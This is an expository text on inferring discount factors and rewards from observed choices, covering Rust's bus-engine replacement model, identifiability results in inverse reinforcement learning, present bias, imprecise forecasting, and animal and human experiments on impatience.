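Rust fitted two versions of the model. In the patient version, γ was 0.9999 per month, so costs a year away counted almost in full. In the impatient version, γ was 0 and Zurcher considered only the current month. Both versions give costs in units of noise, but Zurcher also supplied the average bill for replacing an engine, which was $9,499 for the 67 newest buses. Dividing this bill by the estimated replacement cost gives λ in dollars.

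| | Patient (γ = 0.9999) | Impatient (γ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost in units of noise | 11.7 | 8.3 |
| Noise scale, λ | $810 | $1,145 |
| Rise in monthly running cost per 5,000 miles | about $4 | about $126 |
| Extra monthly running cost at 300,000 miles | about $230 | about $7,500 |

Someone who ignores the future has no reason to spend $9,499 on an engine unless keeping the old one would cost about as much this month. A model with an impatient Zurcher can therefore fit the replacements only with enormous running costs and more noise. A patient Zurcher would replace the engine for a small monthly saving, because the saving continues for years.

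The patient version fitted better. If Zurcher had been impatient, the probability of a difference in fit this large would have been about 3% for the newest buses and 5% for the others. For all 104 buses together it was 0.04%, but that test assumes that every bus had the same costs, which is clearly inconsistent with the data. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, found a small error in the original processing of the mileage data, but correcting it hardly changed these results.

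The comparison depends much more on how the model relates running costs to mileage. The figures above assume that costs rise in a straight line. Rust also tried other cost curves. For each one, the table shows how many times more probable the engine replacements across all 104 buses were under the patient version than under the impatient one.

| Assumed shape of the running costs | Patient version's advantage |
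|---|---|
| Straight line | 600 times |
| Square root | 30 times |
| Quadratic | 4 times |
| Cubic | 0.9 times |
| Any shape at all | 1 (no difference) |

The impatient version fits slightly better with a cubic cost curve, and the two versions fit equally well if costs can take any shape. The records are therefore evidence against impatience only when combined with a simple cost curve. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) makes the general point that the data usually determine the discount factor if payoffs follow a known formula with a few unknown parameters, but may not if payoffs are unrestricted.

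Even with the straight line, Rust could not estimate γ precisely. Changing it from 0.98 to 0.999999 per month made almost no difference to the fit, although 0.98 reduces the weight of a cost one year away to 78% and 0.999999 leaves it almost unchanged. A lower γ and a higher replacement cost both make Zurcher postpone replacements, so a change in one can offset a change in the other.

Rust's better reasons for preferring the patient version came from outside the records. An extra $7,500 a month for an old engine is implausible, and Zurcher told him that maintenance costs rise very slowly with mileage. Rust also showed Zurcher several curves for the monthly chance of replacement, and Zurcher picked the ones that level off at 7% or 8% after 350,000 miles. In the impatient version for the 37 older buses, the chance climbs above 20% by 450,000 miles. Rust could not have settled this from the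 records, because few engines lasted beyond 300,000 miles.

The choice of version matters for predicting what Zurcher would do if engine prices changed. For the older buses, both versions predict the same number of replacements at the actual price of parts, $4,343. The impatient version predicts many more replacements than the patient one if parts become cheap and many fewer if they become expensive. Prices had hardly varied, so ten years of records contained almost no direct evidence of how he would respond to such changes.

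### Why every combination of discounting and noise fits

The last row of the table, where the patient version has no advantage, is an example of a general result. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, gives a formula for all the rewards that would produce a given pattern of softmax choices. The formula applies to any problem in which a person moves between states, such as an engine's mileage bands, and discounts exponentially.

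Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, and let v(s) be the value of being in that state, including everything that may follow. The derivation takes three steps:

1. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, s′: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)].
2. A softmax chooser takes the action with probability π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − v(s))/λ). For these probabilities to add up to 1, v(s) must equal λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where the sum covers all the actions.
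3. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

With unlimited data, the observer knows π and how each action changes the state, but has no direct information about v. Cao and colleagues prove that every function v gives exactly one set of rewards, and that a person with those rewards would behave exactly as observed. This holds for every γ from 0 up to but not including 1, and for every λ above 0. So if the rewards can be anything, unlimited data from one environment do not narrow down the discount factor or the noise at all.

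The simplest case is γ = 0 with v = 0 everywhere. The reward for each action is then λ log π(a|s), so the observer describes a person who ignores the future and likes each action in proportion to the logarithm of how often they take it. This description fits any behaviour perfectly without explaining it.

This happens because there are more unknown rewards than observed probabilities. Rust divided mileage into 90 bands, and Zurcher had two options in each, so there are 180 rewards. His behaviour gives only 90 probabilities, one for each band, because the chance of keeping an engine is 1 minus the chance of replacing it. Even an observer who knows γ and λ therefore needs 90 more numbers, which v provides.

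Economists reached a similar conclusion earlier. Rust noted in 1987 that γ cannot be inferred without some prior knowledge of the form of the utilities, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved a general version in 2002. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) reports that researchers usually respond by fixing the discount factor at a plausible value, such as 0.95, or by assuming a convenient formula for the utilities. Both approaches produce an estimate, but they often lack an economic justification.

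### An engine that is either new or worn

Consider a smaller example in which an engine is either new or worn. If the manager keeps the engine, it is worn next month, and if he replaces it, it is new next month. He replaces 5% of new engines and 50% of worn ones. We also assume that running a new engine costs nothing and that replacing an engine costs the same in either state.

We can use the second assumption to work out how much more a new engine is worth than a worn one. Replacing an engine costs the same and leads to the same state whether the engine is new or worn, so the manager replaces worn engines ten times as often only because keeping them is less attractive. The difference in value, by the formula, is λ ln(0.50/0.05), or 2.303λ.

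The two costs follow from this:

- **Replacement.** With a new engine, the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of keeping it, so keeping leads by λ ln 19 = 2.944λ. Replacing costs the full bill but means having a new engine next month, which is worth 2.303γλ today. The bill must therefore be λ(2.944 + 2.303γ).
- **Running a worn engine.** Here the manager is equally likely to keep or replace, so the two options must be equally good. The running cost must equal the bill minus the 2.303γλ benefit, which leaves 2.944λ whatever γ is.

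An observer who knows two costs can work out both the noise (λ) and the discounting (γ). If a worn engine costs $2,944 a month to run, λ must be $1,000. If replacing it costs $4,500, then 2.944 + 2.303γ = 4.5, so γ is about 0.68.

If the observer knows only one of these figures, the ambiguity returns. Suppose they know the $4,500 bill but not the running cost, much as Rust knew the price of an engine but not what Zurcher thought breakdowns cost. All three rows of this table reproduce the 5% and the 50% exactly.

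| γ | λ | Monthly running cost of a worn engine | Chance of replacing a worn engine in the bus's last month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,528 | $4,500 | 50% |
| 0.5 | $1,099 | $3,235 | 24% |
| 0.9 | $897 | $2,641 | 11% |

As in Rust's estimates, the more impatient manager needs higher running costs and more noise.

The last column shows what would happen if the company were about to scrap the bus. A new engine would then have no future benefit, so a patient manager would rarely pay for one. A manager with γ = 0 never took that benefit into account, so he would replace engines as often as before. The log-odds of replacing a worn engine in the last month are −2.303γ. If the manager does so 17.4% of the time, γ is 0.68. The observer can calculate this without knowing any costs in dollars.

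This works only if the manager knows that the bus is about to be retired, if a new engine adds nothing to its scrap value, and if the costs are otherwise the same as in any other month. Abbring and Daljord describe a similar argument from research on mobile phone plans, where choices in the last period show the utilities and choices in the period before show the discount factor. Cao and colleagues prove a related result for an observer who knows γ and λ. Behaviour up to the end determines the rewards, apart from a constant added to all of them, if the rewards stay the same over time, the final payoff is known, and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied paths.

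### How accurate the known costs must be

In the two-state example, the known costs have to be accurate. The two equations combine into

γ = 1.279 × (replacement bill ÷ running cost − 1).

If the observer believes that a worn engine costs $2,700 a month instead of $2,944, an error of about 8%, the estimate of γ rises from 0.68 to 0.85. If the observer believes the cost is below about $2,525, γ would have to be above 1, which would at least alert the observer that something was wrong.

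Errors in the assumptions also affect the estimates. Suppose the company can reuse parts from a nearly new engine, so that replacing one costs $500 less than replacing a worn one. With the same running cost and a cost of $4,500 to replace a worn engine, the estimates become λ = $830 and γ = 0.65. In this case the observer would misjudge the noise more than the discounting.

The engine example is also unusually favourable, because money is a reasonable measure of what a bus company cares about. An observer could not learn how much a smoker enjoys cigarettes from the bill for them.

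### Changing next month but not this month

Another way to measure discounting is to find a variable that affects future rewards but not today's. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. If people respond to the variable, they must be giving the future some weight.

Suppose the company books some buses on a hilly route for next month only, and the manager already knows which ones. The booking doesn't change this month's costs. During the hilly month, he replaces 80% of worn engines and 5% of new ones. Otherwise he behaves as before.

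The replacement rates again show how much more a new engine is worth than a worn one. In an ordinary month the difference is 2.303λ, and in a hilly month it is λ ln(0.80/0.05), or 2.773λ. The booking therefore makes a new engine worth 0.47λ more next month. This should raise the log-odds of replacing a worn engine now by 0.47γ.

If the manager replaces worn engines on 57.9% of the booked buses, instead of the usual 50%, the log-odds of replacement rise by 0.32. Then γ is 0.32/0.47, or 0.68. The noise scale cancels out, so the observer does not need to know it.

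But the effect is small. A manager with γ = 0.95 would replace the worn engines of 61.0% of the booked buses. Even an observer who knew all the other probabilities exactly would need about 1,000 decisions about booked buses to put the predictions of 57.9% and 61.0% two standard errors apart. The method would also fail if the company tended to book buses that were already in poor condition, since the booking would then be related to this month's costs.

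Abbring and Daljord give an example from Medicare Part D, the US government's drug insurance for older people. In the data they describe, patients paid 25% of the cost of their drugs while their yearly total was between $275 and $2,510, and the full cost from there up to $5,726. A patient who ignores the future has no reason to cut back before reaching $2,510, but one who looks ahead may do so, especially if the total is approaching that level late in the year. The exclusion restriction is that a given prescription is equally useful to the patient at two different totals below $2,510.

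Abbring and Daljord prove that one such restriction generally leaves several possible values for the discount factor, although many researchers had assumed it would always determine a single value. In one of their examples, both 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same data. This can happen because γ sets the weight of next period's value and also affects how large the differences in that value are, since they depend on later periods. Someone who gives little weight to a large difference can therefore behave like someone who gives a lot of weight to a small one.

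Magnac and Thesmar had proved that a different restriction gives a single answer. It applies to today's reward together with part of what follows, assuming the person takes a particular option next period. Abbring and Daljord argue that this restriction is hard to interpret or check in most applications, and that empirical papers often cite the result as if it were about today's reward alone.

The bus example avoids the difficulty. Replacing the engine next month cancels any effect of this month's choice, because the engine is new again either way. Restricting today's reward is then equivalent to Magnac and Thesmar's condition, so only one γ fits. Other problems may need a second restriction to rule out the extra solutions.

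All these results also assume the observer knows the distribution of the noise. Abbring and Daljord cite work by Norets and Tang showing that, even if the utilities follow a known formula, a range of discount factors can fit the behaviour when the noise is allowed to deviate from the assumed distribution. If the distribution is almost unrestricted, any discount factor from 0 to 1 fits.

### Exclusion restrictions and present bias

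If a person has present bias, the observer must identify two discounting parameters. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study this case for sophisticated people. Exclusion restrictions can still help, but the observer needs at least two of them and data from at least three periods.

The first step is easier. In the second-last period, the person weighs a reward now against rewards one period away, which are weighted by the present-bias factor multiplied by γ. Choices in that period can therefore reveal only the product, not the two factors separately. Ana and Ben, who both quit partway through a task in the deadline example, had the same product.

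To separate the two factors, the observer must look one period further back. At that point, the person knows that their later self will be present-biased and will make choices they would not endorse now. How much the two selves disagree depends only on the present-bias factor, but the effect on today's choice is usually slight. In simulations, Abbring and colleagues estimated the two factors' product precisely but each factor poorly, because the two play nearly interchangeable roles. They report the same problem in an application to margarine purchases.

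More data of the same kind would help only slowly, so they suggest looking for preference reversals or for people who pay to restrict their own future choices. These people give up options without receiving anything today, which steady discounting cannot easily explain. Finding that people don't want restrictions would be less informative, as Heidhues and Strack's model of deadlines showed.

### Two managers with the same costs

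Cao and colleagues offer a remedy that does not require knowing any of the rewards. If two people have the same rewards but different known discount factors, their behaviour together can determine the rewards, apart from a constant added to all of them.

Suppose the manager in the two-state example has γ = 0.676 and a colleague at another depot has γ = 0. Both have a noise scale of $1,000, which the observer knows. The colleague replaces 17.4% of worn engines and 1.1% of new ones. The observer no longer assumes that a replacement costs the same for both kinds of engine.

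1. The colleague considers only this month, so the log-odds of replacing show the immediate costs directly. They are −1.556 for a worn engine and −4.5 for a new one. Replacing therefore costs $1,556 more than keeping when the engine is worn, and $4,500 more when it is new.
2. The manager is equally likely to keep or replace a worn engine, so the future benefit of a new engine must be worth $1,556 to him today. Dividing by 0.676 gives a benefit of about $2,300 next month.
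3. The manager replaces worn engines ten times as often as new ones. With λ at $1,000, a difference of $2,300 in the value of the two states is exactly enough to explain this. A replacement must therefore cost the same in both states.

The observer has now found out something that had to be assumed in the earlier calculation. The zero point is still arbitrary, but it does not affect any choice.

The two discount factors have to be far enough apart. If the colleague had γ = 0.6 instead of 0, they would replace 47% of worn engines and 4.4% of new ones, compared with the manager's 50% and 5%. The observer would have to work out all the rewards from these small differences, and ordinary sampling error could be larger than the differences themselves. Cao and colleagues give a numerical test for whether the equations are stable enough to use.

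The choices must also affect what happens next. If the company fitted a new engine every month whatever the manager decided, both managers would make the same choices, however different their discount factors were, so comparing them would add no information.

The same method works with one discount factor and two environments, if actions change the state in sufficiently different ways in each. For instance, replacement engines at one depot might sometimes be faulty. A single person could work in both environments, so the observer would not have to assume that two people share the same rewards.

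These remedies recover rewards from known discount factors, which an observer of human behaviour usually doesn't have. To use two managers, the observer would first have to measure their discounting in some other way, for example from their choices about delayed money, and hope that people discount engine costs as they discount cash.

### When the discounting is not exponential

The gym member in Skalse and Abate's example discounts hyperbolically, so the formula for the bus manager does not apply directly. Skalse and Abate extended softmax choice to naive, sophisticated and resolute people. Resolute people stick to the plan that seemed best at the start. Without noise, a resolute gym member would buy the membership and use it.

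For the naive and sophisticated versions, Skalse and Abate describe exactly which rewards the observer can't tell apart. Two sets of rewards produce the same behaviour if, in each state, switching from one set to the other adds the same amount to the value of every option. This amount corresponds to the unknown function v in the engine example.

If a person discounts exponentially, an observer can tell what is best for them by their own discounting despite this ambiguity, because it is the option they choose most often in each state. If they discount hyperbolically, their most frequent choice shows only what looks best at that moment. To find out what would be best with steady discounting or none, the observer has to weigh the same rewards differently, and the answer then depends on the unknown amounts.

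The gym example shows how serious this can be. Suppose the observer knows that the member is naive, that k = 1 and β = 1, and that going home is worth 0. The member buys with probability 73% and then goes home with probability 73%. All three rows of this table predict exactly these probabilities.

| Reward for buying | Reward for exercising | Later benefit | Total if they buy and exercise | Total if they buy and go home |
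|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −16 | 30 | 13 | −1 |
| 1 | −3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last two columns, later rewards count in full. By that standard, the people in the first two rows should exercise, but the person in the third row should go home. That person enjoys joining a gym, mildly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it. An adviser who had watched the member's behaviour for years would not know whether to encourage them to exercise.

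Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of failure can occur in nearly every environment where the person's actions affect which states they reach. The main exception is when the standard for what is best gives the next period the same weight as the person does. With k = 1 that weight is a half, which γ = 0.5 matches. By that standard, exercising is worth −1 to the member in every row, and the best choice at the gym is always to go home. If the two kinds of discounting agree about the next period but differ later on, the failure still occurs in some environments.

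The theorem allows the rewards to take any values, but a modest restriction on them can sometimes be enough to determine the advice. In the gym example, suppose the observer knows that the member doesn't enjoy paying for a membership, so the reward for buying is at most 0. The later benefit must then be at least 18, and with no discounting the member should exercise. If the observer knows that the reward for buying is exactly −1, the benefit must be 30. The inferred benefit is less certain than the advice, because it changes by 12 when the reward for buying changes by 1.

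Without such a restriction, the observer could change the environment so that the benefit comes in the same period as the exercise. The person in the first row would then exercise almost always, the person in the second row 73% of the time, and the person in the third row 27% of the time.

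## A patient person with imprecise forecasts of the future

In the cases so far, discounting and noise were separate causes, and the observer had to work out how much of the behaviour each explained. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, question this separation with a model of a person who gives future outcomes their full weight but can't predict them accurately. This alone makes the person choose as if they discounted hyperbolically.

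In one example, a driver sees a pothole in the distance. The driver would lose 2 units of utility by steering around it and 4 by hitting it. Hitting most potholes loses only about 1, and the driver can barely judge the size of this one from so far away, so on average their best estimate of the loss is 1.3. They drive on and hit it. An observer who knew how big the pothole was might conclude that the driver didn't care about anything more than a few seconds away.

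### How imprecise forecasts produce discounting

Suppose a person imagines a future outcome to judge how much it will matter to them. Let u be the outcome's true utility and t the delay in days.

1. The person's forecast is u plus an error. The error is zero on average, and its variance is nt, so it grows in proportion to the delay.
2. Before making the forecast, the person expects outcomes of this kind to have a utility of zero on average, with variance p. This is their prior.
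3. If both distributions are normal, Bayes' rule says that the best estimate is the forecast multiplied by p/(p + nt).
4. Over many forecasts the errors cancel out, so the average estimate is u × 1/(1 + αt), where α = n/p.

This is the formula for hyperbolic discounting, with α in place of k. If α is 0.1 per day, an outcome 30 days away gets an average weight of 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, the same weight a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.1 would give it.

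The person is right to scale the forecasts down. A very high forecast probably contains a large positive error, so someone who took such forecasts at face value would usually be disappointed. As the delay grows, the forecast becomes weaker evidence and the person relies more on the prior.

The hyperbolic shape depends on the variance growing in proportion to the delay. Gabaix and Laibson prove that apparent impatience also declines with delay if the variance grows more slowly. To get steady exponential discounting, the variance would have to grow exponentially, which they consider a heroic assumption.

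The estimates also depend on the prior, which Gabaix and Laibson centre on zero for several reasons, for instance that good and bad events are both common. But if the person expects outcomes of a certain kind to be worth 1 on average, their estimates get closer to 1 the further away the outcomes are. With α = 0.1, an outcome worth 3 looks like 1.5 from 30 days away, while one worth 0.5 looks like 0.875. The second outcome seems better the further away it is, which no positive discount rate could explain. An observer who knew what people expected could therefore look for mediocre outcomes that become less attractive as they approach.

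### Noise in the estimate and noise in the choice

Softmax noise affects how a person chooses between options but not how they value them. A patient person with only this kind of noise would choose $100 in 30 days over $50 now more than half the time, however noisy they were. Forecasting errors can make a patient person choose the $100 much less than half the time, because the person responds to these errors by relying more on the prior.

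Suppose a patient person has α = 0.1 and a prior standard deviation of $110, again with each dollar as one unit of utility. They know what $50 is worth today but have to forecast what $100 will be worth to them in a month. Their estimate averages $25, with a standard deviation of about $48, so they wait for the $100 30% of the time. If the immediate sum drops to $20, they wait 54% of the time. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.1 and β = 0.034 would wait equally often in both cases. The two-offer method that separated discounting from softmax noise would therefore yield a discount rate of 0.1 for someone who doesn't discount at all.

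Other delays would reveal a difference. The table shows how often each person would take $100 at various delays over $50 now.

| Delay of the $100 | Average value of the $100 to both people | Hyperbolic discounter with softmax noise | Patient forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | 84% | 100% |
| 10 days | $50 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 days | $25 | 30% | 30% |
| 90 days | $10 | 20% | 11% |
| 1 year | $2.67 | 17% | 0.4% |

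The softmax chooser is equally noisy at every delay, but the forecaster's estimates vary most at 10 days. At shorter delays the forecasts are more accurate, and at longer delays the forecaster gives them so little weight that even large errors hardly affect the choice.

But this pattern shows only that the noise varies with the delay. A true discounter whose noise varied in the same way would make the same choices. Gabaix and Laibson describe a "confused social scientist" who believes that the person discounts, and who fits a standard model with normally distributed noise. They prove that this scientist's estimated discount function matches the person's apparent discounting exactly, and that the estimated utilities are correct.

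The scientist is wrong about why the person takes the $50, which matters for advice and for some predictions. An impatient person who takes the $50 gets what they want, but a patient person with imprecise forecasts would have been better off with the $100, and would take it more often if someone helped them see what it would be worth.

In the earlier cases, learning that a person chose erratically gave the observer less reason to infer steep discounting. In this model, by contrast, learning that a person forecasts badly should lead the observer to expect steeper apparent discounting, but to attribute less of it to the person's preferences.

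### What should change with experience

If apparent impatience comes from poor forecasts, better forecasts should reduce it. Suppose the person in the example imagines the $100 four times, with independent errors, and averages the results. The error variance falls to a quarter, α drops to 0.025, and the average weight at 30 days rises from 0.25 to 0.57. They wait 55% of the time instead of 30%. Their estimates also vary slightly more, because they rely more on their forecasts. An observer therefore can't judge how well someone forecasts by how consistently they choose.

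Gabaix and Laibson therefore predict more patience from people who are intelligent, are familiar with the kind of decision, have time to think or have a lot at stake. They cite studies in which people with higher IQ scores discounted less, and one in which people were more patient about a choice presented as an investment than about the usual choice between money now and money later. In another study, people divided a task between the present and a later date, and those who had to think about it for an hour before deciding chose more patiently. They also cite an experiment in which older workers learned how much their pensions would grow if they claimed them later. A year later, the share in work was four percentage points higher.

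Careless answers could explain much of this evidence, and also the results of the memory experiment by Hinson and colleagues, which Gabaix and Laibson count as support for their account. Delayed offers that most people turn down for immediate money would again help separate the two explanations. Better forecasts should make people wait more often for these offers too, while answering more carefully should make them wait less often.

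The pension experiment is harder to explain as carelessness, because people changed their behaviour when they were given information about the future. Similarly, Enke and Graeber report in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. Someone who was sure they preferred the earlier money would have little use for such advice.

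### Monkeys that wait when they forage

As evidence for the effect of familiarity, Gabaix and Laibson report that monkeys seem to discount by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but very little in a task with similar timing that resembles foraging.

In *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, Blanchard and Hayden (2015) tested four rhesus macaques on both tasks within the same sessions. In the abstract task, a monkey chose between two coloured bars on a screen. Each bar's colour showed the amount of drink, and its height showed the delay, up to six seconds. An earlier reward was followed by a longer pause, so every trial lasted equally long whichever bar the monkey chose. A patient monkey should therefore always have taken the larger reward.

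The fitted hyperbolic discount rates ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 per second, so a drink loses between 28% and 43% of its value in the first second. The 10% that Gabaix and Laibson quote therefore understates how impatient the monkeys seemed over short delays.

In the foraging task, the monkey could stay in a "patch" and get a drink after 0.6 seconds, but each drink was smaller than the one before. If it left, it had to wait between 5 and 13 seconds with no reward, after which the drinks returned to full size. A monkey that discounted steeply would stay too long, because leaving meant a long wait. The monkeys left at close to the times that would bring them the most drink per second, and much earlier than their discount rates from the first task predicted. On days when a monkey was more impatient than usual in one task, it did not tend to be more impatient in the other.

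So the discount rate from the abstract task doesn't measure a general preference for early rewards. Blanchard and Hayden think the monkeys never understood the pause after the reward. A monkey that ignores the pause will think small, quick rewards let it start the next trial sooner. This misunderstanding is systematic, whereas Gabaix and Laibson's model assumes forecasts that are right on average. The experiment supports their conclusion that apparent impatience need not be a preference, but isn't direct evidence for the process they describe.

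*Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (Kane, Bornstein and colleagues, 2019) reached a different conclusion. Rats pressed a lever for sugar water and got less with each press. They could leave for a fresh supply, but had to wait for it. They consistently stayed too long.

Two of the experiments tested whether the rats were ignoring the pauses after rewards. In one, Kane and colleagues moved 3 seconds of waiting from after the reward to before it, keeping each press at 15 seconds in total. The rats left about two presses earlier, although they were earning sugar water at the same rate. Rats that ignored the pause after the reward would also leave earlier. But in the other experiment, a second group of rats left earlier when that pause was 12 seconds instead of 3, so they had noticed it.

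The second group of rats also did a standard choice task with delayed rewards. A combination of a fast and a slow discount rate best described their behaviour in both tasks. For three of the eight rats, discounting estimated from foraging predicted behaviour in the choice task better than discounting estimated from the choice task itself. Estimates from the choice task predicted foraging less well than estimates from foraging did for all eight rats.

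Kane and colleagues conclude that the rats have genuine time preferences. Their results count against the idea that animals only seem impatient in tasks they don't understand. But as they mention, imperfect foresight can also produce hyperbolic preferences, and it might do so in both tasks.

### The same pattern without any delay

In experiments with people, researchers can remove the delay and see whether behaviour that looks like discounting remains. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, asked 500 people two kinds of question. One kind was about delayed money, such as how much cash today would be as good as $50 in 12 months. The other replaced each month of delay with a 4% reduction, so people had to value $50 after it had been "shrunk" by 4% 12 times. This money was paid at once, and the right answer was $30.64. The questions about delay were hypothetical, but the others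 could earn people real money.

People made similar mistakes in both tasks. They undervalued the shrunken money when there were few steps and overvalued it when there were many. Enke and colleagues converted each answer into a yearly rate of impatience. With real delays, this rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year. With shrunken money, it fell by 4.8 points for every 12 steps, 86% as much, although the correct rate was the same for every question.

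The people who gave low values to shrunken money also tended to give low values to delayed money. The correlation was 0.34, which Enke and colleagues say is about as high as the correlation between people's answers to identical questions about delay asked several months apart.

They then estimated present bias from the shape of these answers, as many studies do. For the shrunken money, the estimated present-bias factor was 0.85, although the true factor was 1 because nothing was delayed. The estimated discount factor of 0.96 per step was correct, so nearly all of the error was in the present-bias estimate.

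To see how much mistakes inflate estimates of present bias for real delays, they asked 645 other people how sure they were of each answer about delayed money. The estimated present-bias factor was 0.87 for answers people were sure of and 0.72 for the rest. By this comparison, mistakes account for about half of the apparent present bias in the less certain answers, and possibly more, since people can be sure of a wrong answer.

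The decline in impatience depended even more on certainty. When people were sure of their answers and gave the same ones again later, the decline was only a tenth as strong as in the other answers. Enke and colleagues infer that mistakes cause at least 90% of the decline. That estimate may be too high, because confident, consistent people can differ from others in other ways. For example, if someone compares every offer with the interest rate at their bank, their answers will be confident, consistent and exponential whatever their time preferences are.

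An experiment with another 302 people avoids that problem. Enke and colleagues wrote either the amounts of money or the dates as arithmetic problems and gave people 25 seconds to answer. People became less sure and less consistent, and their impatience declined more steeply with delay. Complexity therefore causes at least some of the pattern.

These results support Gabaix and Laibson's general point that errors can look like time preferences, but fit their model less well, because money that arrives today requires no forecast. Enke and colleagues suggest that people have difficulty combining several pieces of information. If so, the errors would grow with the number of steps rather than with time.

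The prior would also have to change. If it were centred on zero, people would undervalue the shrunken money in every question, but they overvalued it when there were many steps. A prior centred on, say, $25 would raise the estimate for $50 shrunk 84 times, which is worth $1.62, and lower the estimate for $50 shrunk once.

Carelessness could produce much the same pattern. Suppose a fifth of people answered at random, with their answers averaging about half the original sum, and everyone else calculated correctly. The average answer would imply a yearly rate of about 80% after one step and about 25% after 84 steps, instead of the correct 39%. The results with shrunken money therefore show that mistakes can imitate hyperbolic discounting, but they don't identify the kind of mistake.

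### Whether people want to restrict their own choices

Gabaix and Laibson's patient forecaster changes their mind much as the gym member did. Offered $50 in 60 days or $100 in 90 days, a person with α = 0.1 values the two at $7.14 and $10 on average, so they usually choose the $100. Sixty days later, the $50 is available immediately and they value the $100 at $25 on average, so they usually switch to the $50 if they still can.

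A sophisticated hyperbolic discounter would foresee this and might pay to restrict their later choice. The forecaster would not pay for that restriction, because they expect to know more in 60 days and want to be free to use that knowledge. The restriction would have served them well in this case, but they cannot know that in advance.

Demand for commitment (restrictions on one's own later choices) therefore looks like a good test. Gabaix and Laibson point out that markets offer few products whose only purpose is commitment. In experiments, people often show some interest in commitment but will pay little or nothing for it.

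A lack of demand for commitment is weak evidence, however, because naive discounters don't want it either, and neither do the sophisticated people in Heidhues and Strack's model of deadlines.

Demand for commitment is not conclusive evidence of a self-control problem either. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered people contracts that penalised them for not going to the gym often enough and had no financial upside. Many accepted, and they exercised significantly more as a result. But about half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often, and hardly anyone can have a self-control problem in both directions.

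We would also expect half if people accepted or refused each contract by coin flip. Some of those who accepted probably wanted help to exercise, while others may like agreeing to offers, which would increase the overlap. The increase in exercise doesn't show who wanted help, because the penalty gives everyone who signs a reason to exercise, including those who signed by mistake.

People who want commitment can also choose the wrong kind. *When Commitment Fails* describes an experiment in which low-income people could open a savings account with regular instalments, and chose both the plan and the penalty for breaking it. Average savings rose considerably, but 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money. They may have defaulted because they chose penalties too small to keep them to the plan. If so, they foresaw their self-control problem but underestimated it.

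Offering each person two opposite contracts, as Carrera and colleagues did, makes commitment a better test. If people accept the contract for more exercise much more often than the one for less, carelessness or a habit of agreeing can't easily explain the difference. The test would still miss naive discounters, who are most likely to need help.

### The case for genuine time preference

Enke and colleagues also found an effect that mistakes don't explain. They offered people choices between money today and money several months later, and the same choices with both payments delayed by another four or six months. The wait between the two payments stayed the same, so it was no harder to take into account. People were more patient when both payments were in the future, by about 4 percentage points a year. When the researchers added the equivalent number of steps to both sums of shrunken money,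 people looked less patient instead, by a similar amount.

The effect of postponing both payments also appeared in two other groups, one of which chose between real food delivery vouchers. It was no larger among people who were less sure of their answers. Enke and colleagues therefore recommend using this effect to measure present bias, although the bias they found this way was much smaller than the shape of the discount curve suggested.

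This shows that something about time affects people's choices, beyond the difficulty of the calculation. It could be a preference for immediate rewards, but Gabaix and Laibson's model predicts the same effect, because people have to forecast the value of a reward six months away but not of an immediate one.

An observer could separate these two explanations by looking at rewards that leave little to forecast. The rats' rewards were nearly this predictable. They received the same sugar water many times, and Kane and colleagues trained them for five days in each foraging condition before recording their choices, yet they still preferred early rewards. One of Blanchard and Hayden's monkeys had over 10,000 practice trials of the abstract task and still had the highest discount rate of the four monkeys. So much practice should have reduced forecasting errors. The animals may still have misjudged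 the delays, but a real preference for early rewards explains their choices at least as well.

The two explanations can also both be true. Gabaix and Laibson leave ordinary discounting and present bias out of their model to isolate the effect of imperfect foresight, but they say all three coexist. In the 2025 version of their paper, Enke and colleagues limit their hypothesis to discount rates over money, and people may well be more impatient about food, effort or cigarettes than about cash.

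For some of the most important choices, an observer can't distinguish discounting from imprecise forecasts by waiting to see whether a person chooses differently after experience improves their forecasts. A smoker has had thousands of chances to learn how a cigarette feels and how the next morning feels, but nobody gets repeated experience of lung disease at 60.

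## Simulated people and the cost of assuming the wrong model

Researchers cannot directly observe how much a real smoker values their health, so they cannot measure the error in an observer's estimate of it. In a simulation, they choose the rewards, model a person who discounts or errs in a known way, and check how well an algorithm recovers the rewards from that person's behaviour.

### Treating short-sightedness as noise

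In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people in small random worlds with ten states and two actions. An algorithm used Bayes' rule to infer which of 64 possible sets of rewards each person had. Each person departed from optimal choice in one of eight ways. Three of these were forms of short-sightedness: a low discount factor, hyperbolic discounting, and a planning limit. A person with a planning limit counts rewards in full for a fixed number of steps and ignores any later rewards.

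When the algorithm assumed softmax choice with β = 10, regardless of how the person actually chose, its conclusions could be worse than its prior, because a wrong model can make an observer confident in a wrong answer. Chan and colleagues score an observer by the negative logarithm of the probability the observer gives to the truth, so lower is better. If two sets of rewards are equally likely at first, an observer who learns nothing scores 0.69, and one who becomes 95% sure of the wrong set scores 3.0.

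In one example, a person in a small grid can walk to a reward at the bottom or a reward at the top. Someone who plans at most four steps ahead doesn't notice the top reward and goes to the bottom. An observer who assumes softmax choice concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one, although this person's walk contains no information about the top reward.

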